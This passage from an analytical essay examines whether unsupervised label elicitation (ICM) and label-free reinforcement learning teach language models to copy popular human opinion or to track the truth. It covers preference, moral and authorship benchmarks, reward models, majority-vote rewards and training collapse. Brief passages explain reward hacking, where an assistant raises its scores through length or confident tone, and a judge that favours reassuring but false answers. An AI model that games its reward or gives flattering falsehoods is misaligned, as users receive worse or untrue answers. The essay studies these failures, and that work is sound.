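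Given the real agreement rate of 66%, a perfect consensus simulator's score on Alpaca could fall within a wide range. If every comparison were equally difficult, each person would give the prevailing answer about 74% of the time, and the simulator would match a majority of three about 83% of the time. But if everyone agreed on roughly a third of the comparisons and chose at random on the rest, no method could predict the random votes better than chance, so the best possible score would be about 66%. ICM's 68% could therefore be close to the best possible score or well below it.

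Dubois and colleagues wanted a cheap substitute for human annotators, so they prompted GPT-4, an earlier OpenAI model, to judge responses as people would. With a single prompt, GPT-4 agreed with the human annotators 65% of the time, almost as often as people agreed with each other. To imitate real annotation data more closely, they used 13 differently designed simulated annotators and reversed their choices at random a quarter of the time. Deliberately imitating human judges thus gives a score on this kind of data close to those in Wen and colleagues' experiment.

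Alpaca can therefore be evidence against only one of the four hypotheses, that the model imitates an individual annotator. A model that learned the consensus would beat one that learned from individuals, and a well-informed writer with ordinary tastes might too. A model that tracked some truth about helpfulness would lose points whenever the voters were wrong.

### Whether more labels would remove the noise

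One reply to the noise argument is that the human baseline, a model trained on 2,048 noisy labels, doesn't have to copy the noise. If annotators give the prevailing answer 70% of the time and their errors are random, a model that learns the most common label for each kind of comparison will learn the prevailing answer. With eleven independent labels on the same question, the majority would match the prevailing answer 92% of the time. A model trained on enough single labels could therefore also learn to simulate the consensus, and ICM would have no advantage from avoiding the noise.

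The reply is correct in principle, but no comparison in the Alpaca training set has eleven labels, so errors have to average out across different comparisons that have something in common. If hundreds of pairs set a complete answer against one that breaks off halfway, the model can learn that people prefer complete answers even if a few careless annotators chose otherwise. A rarer consideration, such as whether a joke suits the occasion, might decide only five pairs, and two or three mistaken labels could then teach the model the wrong lesson. With about 2,000 labels, noise therefore probably lowers accuracy somewhat, and this could account for a 2.5-point gap. If so, the gap should shrink as the number of crowd labels grows.

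The GPT-4o labels are some evidence that noise is not the whole explanation. Each was the majority of ten sampled answers, so they should have contained much less random variation than single human judgements, but training on them gave 65.2%, no better than the 65.5% from crowd labels. GPT-4o's preferences may have differed systematically from those of the voters, which could have lowered accuracy about as much as the annotators' noise did. Wen and colleagues suggest that the human data used to train GPT-4o may have limited its judgement. That is a puzzling explanation for a low score on this test, because the gold labels are human votes, which should have been easier to predict for a model that had learned the usual human biases.

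If the averaging works, it weakens the objection based on random noise, but the gold labels still contain the errors that annotators share. If most people prefer the longer response even when it is worse, that preference appears in both the single training labels and the four-person vote, and a model scores higher by adopting it. A larger training set would make the human baseline fairer, but beating that baseline would still only show better agreement with the voters.

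### Moral judgements

The same difficulty is clearest in a study of moral questions. Alizadeh and colleagues applied ICM to four base models (two sizes of Llama 3.1, Mistral 7B and OLMo2 13B). They concluded that base models have moral reasoning abilities that people can draw out without supervision. But most of their evidence comes from two collections of human opinion.

The Commonsense Norm Bank contains about 1.7 million crowdsourced judgements on claims such as "It's polite to quit a job with no notice". It was released as a record of what participants thought, without any claim that they were right. On a sample of 2,024 items, ICM labels agreed with the recorded judgements at least 81% of the time for every model. Unaided, the larger Llama agreed about 75% of the time, and the smaller one did only slightly better than chance. For three of the four models, fine-tuning on ICM labels did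 slightly better than fine-tuning on human ones.

The other collection, ETHICS, has separate tasks for different moral frameworks, and Alizadeh and colleagues used 1,024 items from each of four. The results varied considerably:

| Task | Model | Base model unaided | ICM labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense morality | Llama 8B | 65% | 86% |
| Commonsense morality | Mistral 7B | 67% | 96% |
| Deontology and justice | Llama 8B | about 58% | about 80% |
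| Deontology and justice | Llama 70B | below 80% | 94% |
| Utilitarianism | Llama 8B | 52% | 60% |
| Utilitarianism | Mistral 7B | 49% | 60% |
| Utilitarianism | Llama 70B | 76% | 82% |

On ETHICS, models fine-tuned on human labels did better than the raw ICM labels, but fine-tuning on ICM labels closed the gap on most tasks. The human-label baseline started from chat models, which had already been through commercial training, while the ICM version started from base models. A small difference between them could therefore come from the starting model rather than the quality of the labels. The Norm Bank also includes material from ETHICS, so the two benchmarks are not fully independent.

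The ETHICS labels come from annotators in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom, and the dataset excludes items on which too few of them agreed. This makes the labels more reliable but also removes many of the cases where a model might have good reason to disagree with the majority. The dataset's longer stories come from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly and other users vote. A base model's training data may include some of those threads and their verdicts.

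*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (2020), which introduced the dataset, gives a rough idea of how closely shared opinion alone can match the labels. Ten English-speaking annotators in India judged each of the short commonsense examples in the test set, and the majority agreed with the original labels 93.9% of the time. The paper suggests that many of the remaining disagreements came from idioms and misunderstandings. Mistral's 96% is on a different sample, but it is in the range expected from a model that had simply learned what English-speaking annotators tend to say.

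When the gold labels are opinions, "surpassing human labels" means predicting held-out human opinions better than a model that learned from a sample of such opinions, which a very good human simulator would do. If there are moral truths that most people miss, a model that tracked them would get a lower score. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) makes a similar comparison more cautiously, using the majority label as a convenient reference point and explicitly not as moral truth. It also records the reasons that annotators and models gave, because two judges can reach the same verdict for different reasons.

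Alizadeh and colleagues ran another test that depends less on polling. It combines 38 statements based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 social groups to make 8,094 claims, and counts an error whenever a model denies a group one of its rights. The base models made errors in 11.97% of cases, the chat models in 9.85%, and ICM labels were wrong in 4.1%. ICM reduced errors by more than 60% for categories such as race, appearance and socioeconomic status. It helped least with religion, sexual orientation and gender identity.

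Here the standard is a published declaration, so the result counts against the idea that ICM just reproduces common prejudice. But the test also suits a coherence objective unusually well, because the correct label for a given right is the same for all 213 groups. Once most groups are labelled as having the right to education, the examples in the prompt make the model more likely to label the next group the same way. This would lower the error rate even if the model did not understand why the groups deserve equal rights.

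Alizadeh and colleagues worded all the statements about what people *should* have so that the correct answer is "true", including negative ones such as that people should not be held in slavery. A model that marked everything true would make no errors on these versions. It would be wrong 18% of the time on the present-tense versions, where seven of the 38 statements are reversed, such as the claim that a group is held in slavery. All the models had lower error rates on the "should" versions, which may partly reflect a tendency to say "true".

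Models trained on human labels also do well on this test. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), which introduced the test, reports an error rate of 1.3% for its own model, Delphi, trained on the Norm Bank's human judgements. Delphi is a different model, and Alizadeh and colleagues adapted the procedure, so the figures are not directly comparable. The 4.1% error rate is still lower than that of models without such moral training, but it is not evidence that ICM labels are better than human ones for this purpose.

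Delphi also shows how much a benchmark depends on whose opinions set the standard. *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022), a critique of the project, reports that an early version responded to "Aborting a baby" with "It's murder", and a later one with "It's acceptable". The paper suggests that the later answer may be closer to the average American view, but notes that it ignores a sizeable minority. It also warns that majority voting can hide differences between experts and laypeople. The change in Delphi's answer would count as an improvement or a new error depending on which group's votes were used to build the benchmark.

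## A task on which human annotators do badly

The gold labels on Alpaca and on most of the moral benchmarks record what people thought, but when the task is to guess which of two blog posts a man wrote, the gold label is a fact that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. Wen and colleagues chose this task because they wanted one on which base models far outperform people, not because they wanted to make AI better at it.

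The posts come from *The Blog Authorship Corpus*, a collection of about 19,300 blogs by people aged 13 to 47, with equal numbers of male and female bloggers in each age group. The gold labels are the bloggers' self-reported genders. Wen and colleagues used Upwork, a freelancing website, to hire five native speakers with long experience of reading and writing. All five judged 48 training pairs, whose labels then served as examples in a prompt, and 100 test pairs, which provided an estimate of human accuracy on a task where guessing would score 50%.

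| Who or what chose the post | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Annotators, 48 training pairs | 53.8% |
| Annotators, 100 test pairs | 60% |
| Model given GPT-4o labels | 77.0% |
| Model given ICM labels | 79.7% |
| Model given gold labels | 80.5% |

A model that answered as these annotators did would be right about 60% of the time, but the ICM model was right almost 80% of the time. This is the strongest single result against the hypothesis that the model imitates annotators. On Alpaca, a model could beat individual annotators by better predicting what other annotators would say, but on this task those predictions are correct only when the annotators are right. Repeating a good reference work would not help either, since none lists the genders of thousands of obscure bloggers. Memorization is harder to exclude, because the corpus is free for research use and may have been in Llama's training text.

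### Five annotators and 148 pairs

The human sample is small, with five annotators each judging 48 pairs. Their accuracy of 53.8% matches 129 correct answers out of 240, but no whole number of correct majority votes out of 48 gives that percentage. Wen and colleagues therefore seem to have averaged the annotators' individual scores instead of taking a majority vote on each pair. If so, the model beat the average annotator, and nobody has reported how it compares with the group's majority vote.

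With 100 test pairs, the 60% has a standard error of two to five points, depending on how often the annotators made the same mistakes, which is far too small to explain a gap of 20 points. The choice of annotators may matter more. Nguyen, Trieschnigg and colleagues (2014), in *Why Gender and Age Prediction from Tweets is Hard*, had thousands of players of an online game guess the sex of 200 Dutch Twitter users from 20 to 40 tweets each. Players who made at least seven guesses were right 71% of the time on average. Flekova, Carpenter and colleagues (2016), in *Analyzing Biases in Human Perception of User Age and Gender from Text*, paid American annotators to judge 2,607 Twitter users from 20 tweets each, and 75.7% of individual judgements were right. People can clearly do better than 60% on some versions of the task, but these figures don't show that Wen and colleagues hired unusually poor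 judges, because 20 tweets may contain more clues than one blog post.

Wen and colleagues also report that a prompt with human-labelled examples did much worse than one with ICM labels. The human labels may have been noisy enough to lower the model's accuracy without teaching it any systematic human error. They were right 53.8% of the time, barely better than chance, and Shrivastava and colleagues found that examples with random labels made the model significantly less accurate on this task than no examples at all.

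### How little there was to elicit

Wen and colleagues put the base model's accuracy without examples at about 65%, which left 15 points for ICM to recover. Shrivastava and colleagues later measured about 75% without examples and about 78% with gold examples, a gap of three points. They are not sure why their figures differ from the earlier ones, but the prompt format may be part of the reason. In their tests, one round of bootstrapping matched the accuracy of the gold examples. When they reran ICM on this task, they did not reproduce the published result.

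The new baseline weakens the claim that a search for coherent labels uncovers a hidden ability, because nearly all of the ability was visible from the start. But it doesn't support the annotator hypothesis either. A base model without any examples already beat the annotators by about 15 points, so it was not reproducing their guesses before ICM began. That advantage came from pretraining, and ICM can't have removed annotators' errors that were never in the model's answers. Beating the annotators also doesn't require training without human labels. GPT-4o had received a great deal of human feedback, and its labels still led to 77.0%, less than three points below ICM.

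It isn't surprising that a base model can infer a blogger's gender from a post. Schler, Koppel and colleagues, in *Effects of age and gender on blogging*, analysed tens of thousands of blogs and found that men and women differ enough in style and content for vocabulary to reveal an unknown author's gender. Nguyen and colleagues review earlier research which found that women tend to use more pronouns and emotion words, and men more numbers and links. A reader will notice that a post is about football but probably won't count its pronouns, while both kinds of clue help a model predict the next word. *Language Models Model Us* reports that GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI chat model, could accurately infer demographic facts about essay writers from the text alone.

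Guessing a blog author's gender differs from most questions on which people hold false beliefs, because blogs are direct evidence of how men and women write, just as the camera footage in the vault example is direct evidence about the vault. The training text contains only what people have written about whether cracking your knuckles is harmful, including their mistakes. A model could therefore be better than people at guessing an author's gender and still repeat their mistakes about knuckle cracking.

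### Uncertainty and shared error

Very different groups of people can average 60%. In one group, everyone might be unsure about every pair and pick the right post with a probability of 60%. In another, everyone might confidently give the same answers and be wrong on 40% of pairs. Voting wouldn't improve the second group's accuracy, because its members all agree. But if members of the first group err independently, a majority vote among 17 of them would be right 80% of the time, which is about ICM's score.

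A score of 80% would rule out imitation of the confident group's consensus, which would score only 60%. It would not rule out imitation of the unsure group's consensus, which could reach 80% or more. The worry about human simulators is mostly about errors that people share and are confident in.

When people guess gender from tweets, some of their errors are random and some are shared. In a game run by Nguyen and colleagues, players split almost evenly on a 40-year-old woman, with 46% of 200 recognizing her as female. But 77% of 181 players took a 16-year-old boy for a girl after reading tweets with hearts and affectionate messages. The majority was right about 84% of the users, compared with 71% for individual players, so much of the individual error was noise. Still, the majority misjudged 32 of the 200 users. With about 210 guesses per user, it would almost never have been wrong if the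 players had erred independently and all users had been equally hard to judge.

Flekova and colleagues found much the same. The majority vote of nine annotators was right 85.8% of the time, and votes beyond the fifth added little. The majority vote of nine independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have been right about 96% of the time. The annotators rated their confidence from 1 to 5, averaging 2.84 for wrong guesses and 3.47 for right ones, which suggests that many of the errors came from people who were unsure.

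The annotators in the blog experiment scored so close to chance that they too were probably unsure most of the time. Wen and colleagues could check this, because they have five answers for each pair. If each annotator had an independent 60% chance of being right on each pair, all five would be wrong on only about one pair in 100, since 0.4⁵ is roughly 0.01. If all five were wrong on ten or fifteen pairs in 100, either the annotators would have to share some mistaken idea about how men and women write, or the posts would have to be misleading.

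### Stereotypes that are right on average

A model might also do well on this task by applying gender stereotypes. Flekova and colleagues found that annotators associated sport, politics, business and technology with male authors, and feelings, shopping, housework and beauty with female authors. All the cues the study identified did correlate with gender in the way annotators assumed, but annotators relied on them too heavily. A model could have learned the same stereotypes from what people write about men and women. If it applied them more consistently than annotators do, it could beat them while sharing their beliefs, and it would mistake a woman who blogs about football for a man.

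This kind of imitation has little effect on overall accuracy. Flekova and colleagues trained two simple word-counting classifiers on the same 2,607 Twitter users, one with the users' self-reported gender as labels and the other with the annotators' majority guesses. On more than 11,000 other users, the first was right 85.3% of the time and the second 83.4%. The types of error they made differed much more. The annotators had mistaken men for women more often than the reverse, and the classifier trained on their guesses did the same. It mislabelled men as women in 9.9% of all test cases and women as men in 6.6%. For the classifier trained on self-reported gender, the figures were 6.9% and 7.8%.

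### Comparing errors pair by pair

A lean of that kind can't appear in the blog experiment, because each pair has one male and one female author and every wrong answer misjudges both. But we can compare which pairs the model and the annotators get wrong. The most useful pairs are those where the annotators agree on the wrong answer, since these are the disagreement cases for this task.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that all five annotators agree on the right answer for 30 of the 100 test pairs and on the wrong answer for 20. They are divided on the other 50, where each is right 60% of the time. A very large crowd with the same tendencies would be right on all 50, and a consensus simulator gives the crowd's answer.

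| Pairs (invented) | Number | One annotator right | Consensus simulator right | Truth-tracker with 20% random error right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators agree and are right | 30 | 30 | 30 | 24 |
| Annotators are divided | 50 | 30 | 50 | 40 |
| Annotators agree and are wrong | 20 | 0 | 0 | 16 |
| All pairs | 100 | 60 | 80 | 80 |

A pure consensus simulator and a model that tracks the truth both score 80% to the annotator's 60%, as in the published result. The two models differ in every group of pairs, but most on the 20 where all the annotators are wrong. The simulator gets none of those right, and the truth-tracker gets 16.

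Shared errors would still not prove imitation, because some posts mislead anyone who has only the text. Nguyen and colleagues also trained a word-counting classifier on Twitter users' actual sex, so it had never learned from anyone's guesses. Their tables imply that it misclassified 21 of the 32 users whom the crowd misjudged (66%), but only 41 of the other 168 (24%). The classifier and the crowd often failed on the same people because those people wrote in ways unusual for their sex. The boy who used hearts mostly talked to female friends on Twitter and may have adapted his style to theirs.

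The analysis therefore needs a control, such as the same base model with gold labels. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that this control gets 8 of the 20 hard pairs right. If the ICM model also gets about 8, its errors probably come from the posts. If it gets none or one, it is more likely following popular belief. This control is imperfect because gold labels may not remove beliefs the base model acquired in pretraining. A word-counting classifier trained only on authors' real genders would be a cleaner control, though it would probably be less accurate.

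Wen and colleagues collected the five labels per pair that such an analysis requires, but they report only average accuracy, and no published paper appears to have compared ICM's errors with those of annotators. Canavan and colleagues come closest by testing features that compete with truth, but they chose those features themselves instead of starting from annotators' mistakes. The existing 100 test pairs might also be too few. If the annotators were mostly unsure, all five may have been wrong on only one or two pairs, and a proper test would need many more pairs to find enough on which people are confidently wrong.

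## Reinforcement learning without human labels

The experiments so far had models choose between existing answers, but an assistant has to write its own. Developers usually train it to do so with reinforcement learning. The model writes many responses, a scoring system rates them, and training makes highly rated kinds of response more likely. Human opinion normally shapes the scores. Wen and colleagues tested whether ICM could replace that human input, and other researchers have had models reward themselves for agreement or confidence.

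The scoring system is usually a reward model, which learns from pairs of responses to the same prompt, each pair with a label for the better response. It gives every response a score, *s*. In the most common design, the probability that response A is better than response B is

p(A is better) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s_A − s_B)))

A two-point lead means a predicted 88% probability that a person prefers the higher-scoring response, whether the scores are 3 and 1 or 103 and 101. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the assistant to raise its scores. Any feature that the reward model overvalues, such as length or a confident tone, can become more common across the assistant's responses. Researchers call it reward hacking when scores rise this way without the responses getting better.

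### From Claude 3.5 Haiku to Claude 4 Sonnet

Wen and colleagues have published two versions of this experiment, with different models and different results.

| | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Model behind the reward model | Claude 3 Haiku | Claude 4 Sonnet |
| Model behind the assistant | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Claude 4 Sonnet |
| Judge of the assistants | Claude 3.5 Sonnet preference model | Claude 4 Opus reward model |
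| ICM reward model against human-supervised one | Better | Worse on average |
| ICM assistant against human-supervised one | Preferred by the judge | Level on average |

In June 2025, Wen and colleagues took preference data that Anthropic had used for its public Claude models and replaced the human labels with ICM's. A reward model trained on ICM's labels beat one trained on the human labels on RewardBench, a benchmark where reward models pick the better of two responses. They then trained an assistant against each reward model, and the judge preferred the assistant trained without human labels.

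For the later version, Wen and colleagues built 5,000 comparisons around the claim "Output A is more helpful, harmless, and honest than Output B". They labelled these with the scalable variant of ICM and trained a reward model on those labels. They trained a second reward model on what they call production-grade human labels. They then used each reward model to train an assistant over 250,000 episodes (attempts at a response) on a mixture of mathematics, coding and instruction following. The judge scored both assistants' responses to RewardBench prompts. The two assistants had about the same average score, but the ICM assistant scored higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and code.

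The claim changed between versions from beating human supervision to matching it. The base models, the judge and probably the details of the labelling changed too, so comparing the two results can't show what caused the difference. But the second version also includes reward models built on Claude 3.5 Haiku, and these suggest that the model's strength matters. With thousands of human labels available, ICM was slightly better than human supervision on Haiku and worse on Sonnet.

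That is the opposite of what one might expect if stronger models needed less human supervision. On TruthfulQA, ICM had caught up with gold labels as the model grew. Wen and colleagues still expect label-free training to outperform human labels once models are broadly superhuman at the tasks, but their Claude results don't yet show a trend in that direction.

### 512 labels and 5,000 labels

Because human labels are expensive, Wen and colleagues also compared a reward model trained on 5,000 ICM-labelled comparisons with one trained on 512 human labels. Averaged over RewardBench, the ICM model beat the human-label model by 15.2% on Haiku and 6% on Sonnet.

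This comparison gives ICM about ten times as many examples, which is fair for comparing cost but not label quality. The published averages allow a rough correction. On Sonnet, ICM scored 0.79 with 5,000 comparisons and 0.74 with 512. The 512 human labels scored 0.73 if the 6% advantage means percentage points, or about 0.75 if it is a relative gain. At equal size, the two kinds of label were therefore about equally good on Sonnet, and ICM's advantage came from having more of them. On Haiku, ICM scored 0.63 with 512 comparisons and the human labels scored 0.54 or 0.60, depending on the same two readings, so ICM's labels do seem to have been better for the weaker model.

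The Sonnet reward model overtook ICM when trained on 5,000 human labels. Much of the difference came from two difficult test sets, Chat-hard and Math-debiased. Most of the reward models scored close to chance on these, but the Sonnet model with 5,000 labels scored 0.66.

Wen and colleagues attribute this to label-free training being unable to take a model beyond what it can already do. That may be right, although 5,000 comparisons seem too few to teach a model much mathematics. Sonnet may already have had some of the mathematical ability, and training on human labels may have elicited it where ICM did not. ICM could have produced labels that follow a simpler standard of quality, one that predicts most human labels well but fails on hard pairs. If people prepared those pairs so that the worse response looks attractive, the pairs would be close to disagreement cases, and human labels did better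 on them.

We also can't tell from a RewardBench score what behaviour a reward model will teach. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (Li, Fan et al., 2026) trained reward models for image captions without human preference labels. The models learned to prefer a caption from the web to an altered copy that, for example, changed a red fence to a blue one. Two models trained on different halves of these alterations tied on a reward benchmark but differed by 6.4 points at judging whether captions described things that weren't in the picture. Two Claude reward models with similar average scores could likewise reward different behaviour.

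### A judge that may have learned from people

The assistants' results also depend on the judge. Wen and colleagues describe it as a "production-grade Claude 4 Opus RM" (reward model) but do not say what labels it learned from. Human preferences probably shaped it, because they also call the human labels behind the comparison assistant "production-grade" and write that current practice relies on people to specify how models should behave, but they do not establish this. Nor do they say what labels trained the Claude 3.5 Sonnet preference model in the paper's first version.

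If the judge learned from human preferences, a high score means it predicts people would like the response. Suppose two assistants answer 100 prompts. On 80 of them, their answers are equally good, and the judge splits its votes evenly. On the other 20, one assistant gives a reassuring but false answer, and the other gives a true but unwelcome one. A judge that has learned that people prefer reassurance picks the false answer all 20 times, so the less truthful assistant wins 60 comparisons to 40.

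The published result may not have come about this way, but a win of this kind can't rule it out. The Alpaca votes had the same problem, except that here a model replaces the voters.

The comparison assistant's reward model learned from Anthropic's own human labels, so if the judge learned from similar ones, the comparison assistant had an advantage. A draw would then be an impressive demonstration that ICM can train a useful assistant. If the judge instead learned mostly from labels written by other Claude models, it might favour the same kinds of responses as those models, which would give ICM the advantage.

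ICM did worse on mathematics and code, where a correct answer depends least on taste. Wen and colleagues suspect that the human labels were better there. ICM appeared to learn faster on chat, reaching a given score on the Chat and Chat-hard prompts about 2.5 times as quickly. Yet most of the reward models could barely distinguish better responses from worse ones on Chat-hard, and the only exception that Wen and colleagues mention was trained on 5,000 human labels. An assistant can evidently raise its score on those prompts, perhaps through general improvements in style or completeness, even if its reward model barely makes the distinctions the prompts were meant to test.

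Imitation alone can also improve results under such judges. In *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy*, Gorbett and Shirazi (2026) rewarded small models for writing text that a second model found unsurprising, as measured by the probability it gave to each word. This trains one model towards what another would say. The trained models beat their starting versions in 52.5% to 71.4% of comparisons, with GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as judges. The second model had already been instruction-tuned, so any human guidance that shaped it could reach the first model without new labels. Gorbett and Shirazi acknowledge that their reward measures how unsurprising a response is, whether or not it is correct.

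### Rewards from a model's own answers

In mathematics, researchers can train a model without labels and then evaluate it without a judge, because a program can check its final answers against known solutions that don't depend on anyone's preferences. Most of this work computes the reward directly from the model's own behaviour instead of using a reward model.

The best-known method comes from *TTRL* (2025), by Zuo and colleagues. The model answers each question 64 times, and the most frequent final answer becomes the label. Responses that reach this answer get a reward of 1 and the others get 0.

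Other methods reward confidence. A language model gives a probability to every word that could come next. Zhao and colleagues (2025) reward "self-certainty", which measures how far these probabilities are from being equal. Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reward low entropy, which means the probabilities are less spread out. With only two possible words, a 50–50 split has an entropy of 0.69 and a self-certainty of 0, while a 90–10 split has an entropy of 0.33 and a self-certainty of 0.51. The 90–10 split gets a higher reward under both methods, even if the favoured word is wrong.

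He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, show that all these rewards push a model in the same general direction. They make the answers it already prefers more likely, an effect called sharpening. For the majority vote, suppose the model gives the most common answer with probability *p*. If training ran until it had fully exploited the current reward, the new probability would be

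p′ = p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

Here β sets how strongly training holds the model to its previous behaviour. In practice, each update moves only part of the way.

If a price of £100 rises by 10% and then falls by 10%, many people wrongly think it is £100 again. The correct answer is £99, because the fall is 10% of £110. Suppose one model answers £99 in 60% of its attempts and another does so in 40%, both answer £100 the rest of the time, and β is 1.

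| Attempts that give £99 (invented example) | At the start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model whose majority is right | 60% | 80% | 92% | 97% |
| Model whose majority is wrong | 40% | 20% | 8% | 3% |

The same rule produced both results, yet the first model seems to have learned the arithmetic of percentages and the second seems to have learned the popular mistake. By the end, each model's answers also agree with one another much more than before, so we cannot tell from agreement which model is right.

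*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates two reasons why a majority vote can be wrong. The sample may happen to miss the model's usual answer, or the usual answer may itself be false. A larger sample helps only with the first problem. If a model gives the correct answer, £99, 60% of the time and £100 the rest of the time, about one vote in 20 will pick £100 with 64 attempts and a coin toss to settle ties. A larger sample makes that rarer. When the model's usual answer is false, a larger sample makes the wrong result more certain.

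He et al. observed both outcomes when they trained a small Qwen model with an entropy reward on 25 mathematics problems, one at a time. On one problem (number 262), the model began with the right answer, its highest-reward attempt stayed right, and training made it more confident. On another (number 222), the highest-reward attempt was nearly always wrong, and training made the model more confident in its error. The model's answer went from wrong to right on two of the 25 problems and from right to wrong on only one.

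### Why wrong votes can still help

Majority voting sometimes gives a model a right answer that its own majority had rejected, so sharpening cannot be its only effect. He et al. trained the model separately on six problems for which the highest-reward attempt was mostly wrong, and it then solved two other problems that it had previously got wrong.

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) offers an explanation. A model learns from hundreds of problems at once, and all of them adjust the same parameters. At ordinary batch sizes, a problem's own reward accounts for less than 1% of the change in how the model answers it. Wrong votes therefore do harm mainly when they push the parameters in the same direction, since unrelated mistakes cancel out.

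The simplest case is a correct reward, *r*, that somebody flips at random with probability ε. A reward of 1 stays 1 with probability 1 − ε, and a reward of 0 becomes 1 with probability ε, so the average reward is

(1 − ε)r + ε(1 − r) = ε + (1 − 2ε)r

The algorithm compares each response with the average for its question, which cancels the constant ε that every response gets. This leaves the correct reward multiplied by 1 − 2ε. With 30% of rewards flipped (ε = 0.3), the expected update is 40% as large but has the same direction.

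Wilson and colleagues checked this by comparing the updates that different rewards produce on the same responses. In this comparison, 1 means a reward moves the model in the same direction as correct answers would, 0 means the directions are unrelated, and a negative value means they are opposed.

| Reward | Share of rewards that are wrong | Agreement with the correct update |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 0.997 |
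| Correct rewards, flipped at random | 20.4% | 1.011 |
| Correct rewards, flipped according to length | 20.4% | 0.287 |
| Correct rewards, flipped according to length | 31.4% | −0.129 |
| A ready-made reward model | – | 0.982 |

The value above 1 is sampling error. Flipping a fifth of the rewards was enough to ruin the update when the flips depended on which responses were longest or shortest, but random flips at the same rate did not change its direction. The ready-made reward model fell slightly short because it applied general preferences to every question.

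Before one training run, the model's majority answer was wrong on 66 of the hardest test problems. After 20 steps of majority-vote training on other problems, it was right on 13 of the 66, about three times as many as resampling alone would produce. On the whole test set, the majority answer from 64 attempts was right 74.7% of the time before training, 77.2% after training on majority votes and 84.5% after training on correct answers.

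The type of error matters for the question of imitation because annotators' random slips cancel out, while popular misconceptions may not. Mistakes in mathematics are often specific to one problem, such as a dropped sign or a misread quantity, so majority voting works well where shared human error is rare. Wilson and colleagues expect it to fail where many questions have a widely held wrong answer, but they did not test this. Separate misconceptions may also push in unrelated directions, although a general habit, such as preferring whatever people commonly say, would give them a common direction.

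### Random rewards

Scores can rise after label-free training even when the reward contains no useful information. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in such rewards, describes an experiment by Shao and colleagues that assigned rewards at random. Qwen2.5-Math-7B still gained 21.4 points on MATH-500, a standard set of mathematics problems, compared with 29.1 points from correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models gained little or got worse. The gains mostly disappeared on the newer problems of the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination.

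The review sets out three explanations:

- **A habit that training strengthens.** The algorithm limits how far one update can change a response's probability. This limit may favour what the model already does often, and for Qwen that includes reasoning in the style of computer code, which helps with mathematics.
- **Memorized answers.** Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, the Qwen model could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of them, while Llama 3.1 8B managed 3.8%. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues that meaningless rewards make Qwen retrieve stored answers instead of working them out.
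- **General strength.** Some models outside the Qwen family also improve, and the bias from the limit may be too small to account for the gains.

Prompt format complicates all three. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that Qwen's mathematics models are very sensitive to it, so a low starting score may partly reflect a prompt that didn't suit the model.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) uses random rewards as a measuring tool, applying them to models saved at different stages of pretraining. Early versions barely improved with either random or correct rewards. Later ones improved with correct rewards, and in mid-training some runs with random rewards also reached high accuracy. The random rewards carried no information about which answers were right, so the ability must largely have been present already.

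Random rewards can raise Qwen's benchmark scores, even though they carry no information about human opinion or the truth. For Qwen at least, improvement without human labels therefore does not show that the reward favours truth over popular belief, because almost any training may bring out what the model learned in pretraining. This objection applies less to Wen and colleagues' main results, which came from Llama and Claude.

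### When the training collapses

Rewards based on a model's own answers often work for a while and then fail. He et al. trained a Qwen model on a large set of mathematics problems with five such rewards. At first, training with majority voting matched training on correct answers or did slightly better. Later, the majority-vote reward kept rising while accuracy fell. Training collapsed after about 1,000 steps even with the most stable settings they found.

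The failures reflected what each reward left out. Rewarding the total probability of a response made responses too short, because each extra word lowers that probability. Rewarding low entropy made the model repeat itself, because repeated phrases are easy to predict. Training with majority voting or self-certainty deteriorated more slowly.

Wrong majorities seem to be a large part of the problem. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) compared ordinary majority voting with a version that left out every wrong vote. The ordinary version improved and then deteriorated quickly, while the other stayed stable. This comparison identifies a cause but doesn't provide a label-free fix, because leaving out the wrong votes requires knowing the correct answers. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that wrong majorities become much more common as questions get harder, and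 hard questions are where people would most like to do without human labels.

The algorithm can also give the least reliable votes the most influence. Many systems divide each reward's distance from the group average by the group's standard deviation. If a fraction *f* of the responses agree with the winning answer, each of them gets a normalized reward of √((1 − f)/f). That is 0.5 when 80% agree and 2 when only 20% do, so each response behind a narrow winner among many scattered answers is reinforced four times as strongly. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) therefore proposes giving no positive reward unless one answer has a large share of the vote and a clear lead. This would keep the model from reinforcing wrong answers that win narrowly, but not wrong answers that it gives consistently.

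Collapse also depends on how problems affect each other. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) reports that collapse worsens with more training problems. Removing the part of the update that problems have in common prevented collapse, and restoring it brought collapse back. In work by He and colleagues, training on small sets likewise avoided collapse. These results fit the account of Wilson and colleagues, who found that even in runs of only nine steps, errors from majority voting built up slightly faster than they would if each step's errors were unrelated to the previous step's.

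Combining rewards may help prevent collapse. *Two is better than one* (2026) pairs voting with self-certainty, because voting doesn't assess the reasoning and self-certainty doesn't assess the answer. The combination resisted collapse over long training, although each result comes from a single run. But stability doesn't show that a model's answers are true, since the second model in the £100 example would be perfectly stable once all its answers were wrong.

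### Rewards for individual steps

A process reward model scores each step of a solution instead of only the final answer. People normally have to label the steps, which is slow and requires expertise. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan et al., 2026) replaces these labels with a method closely related to ICM's mutual predictability.

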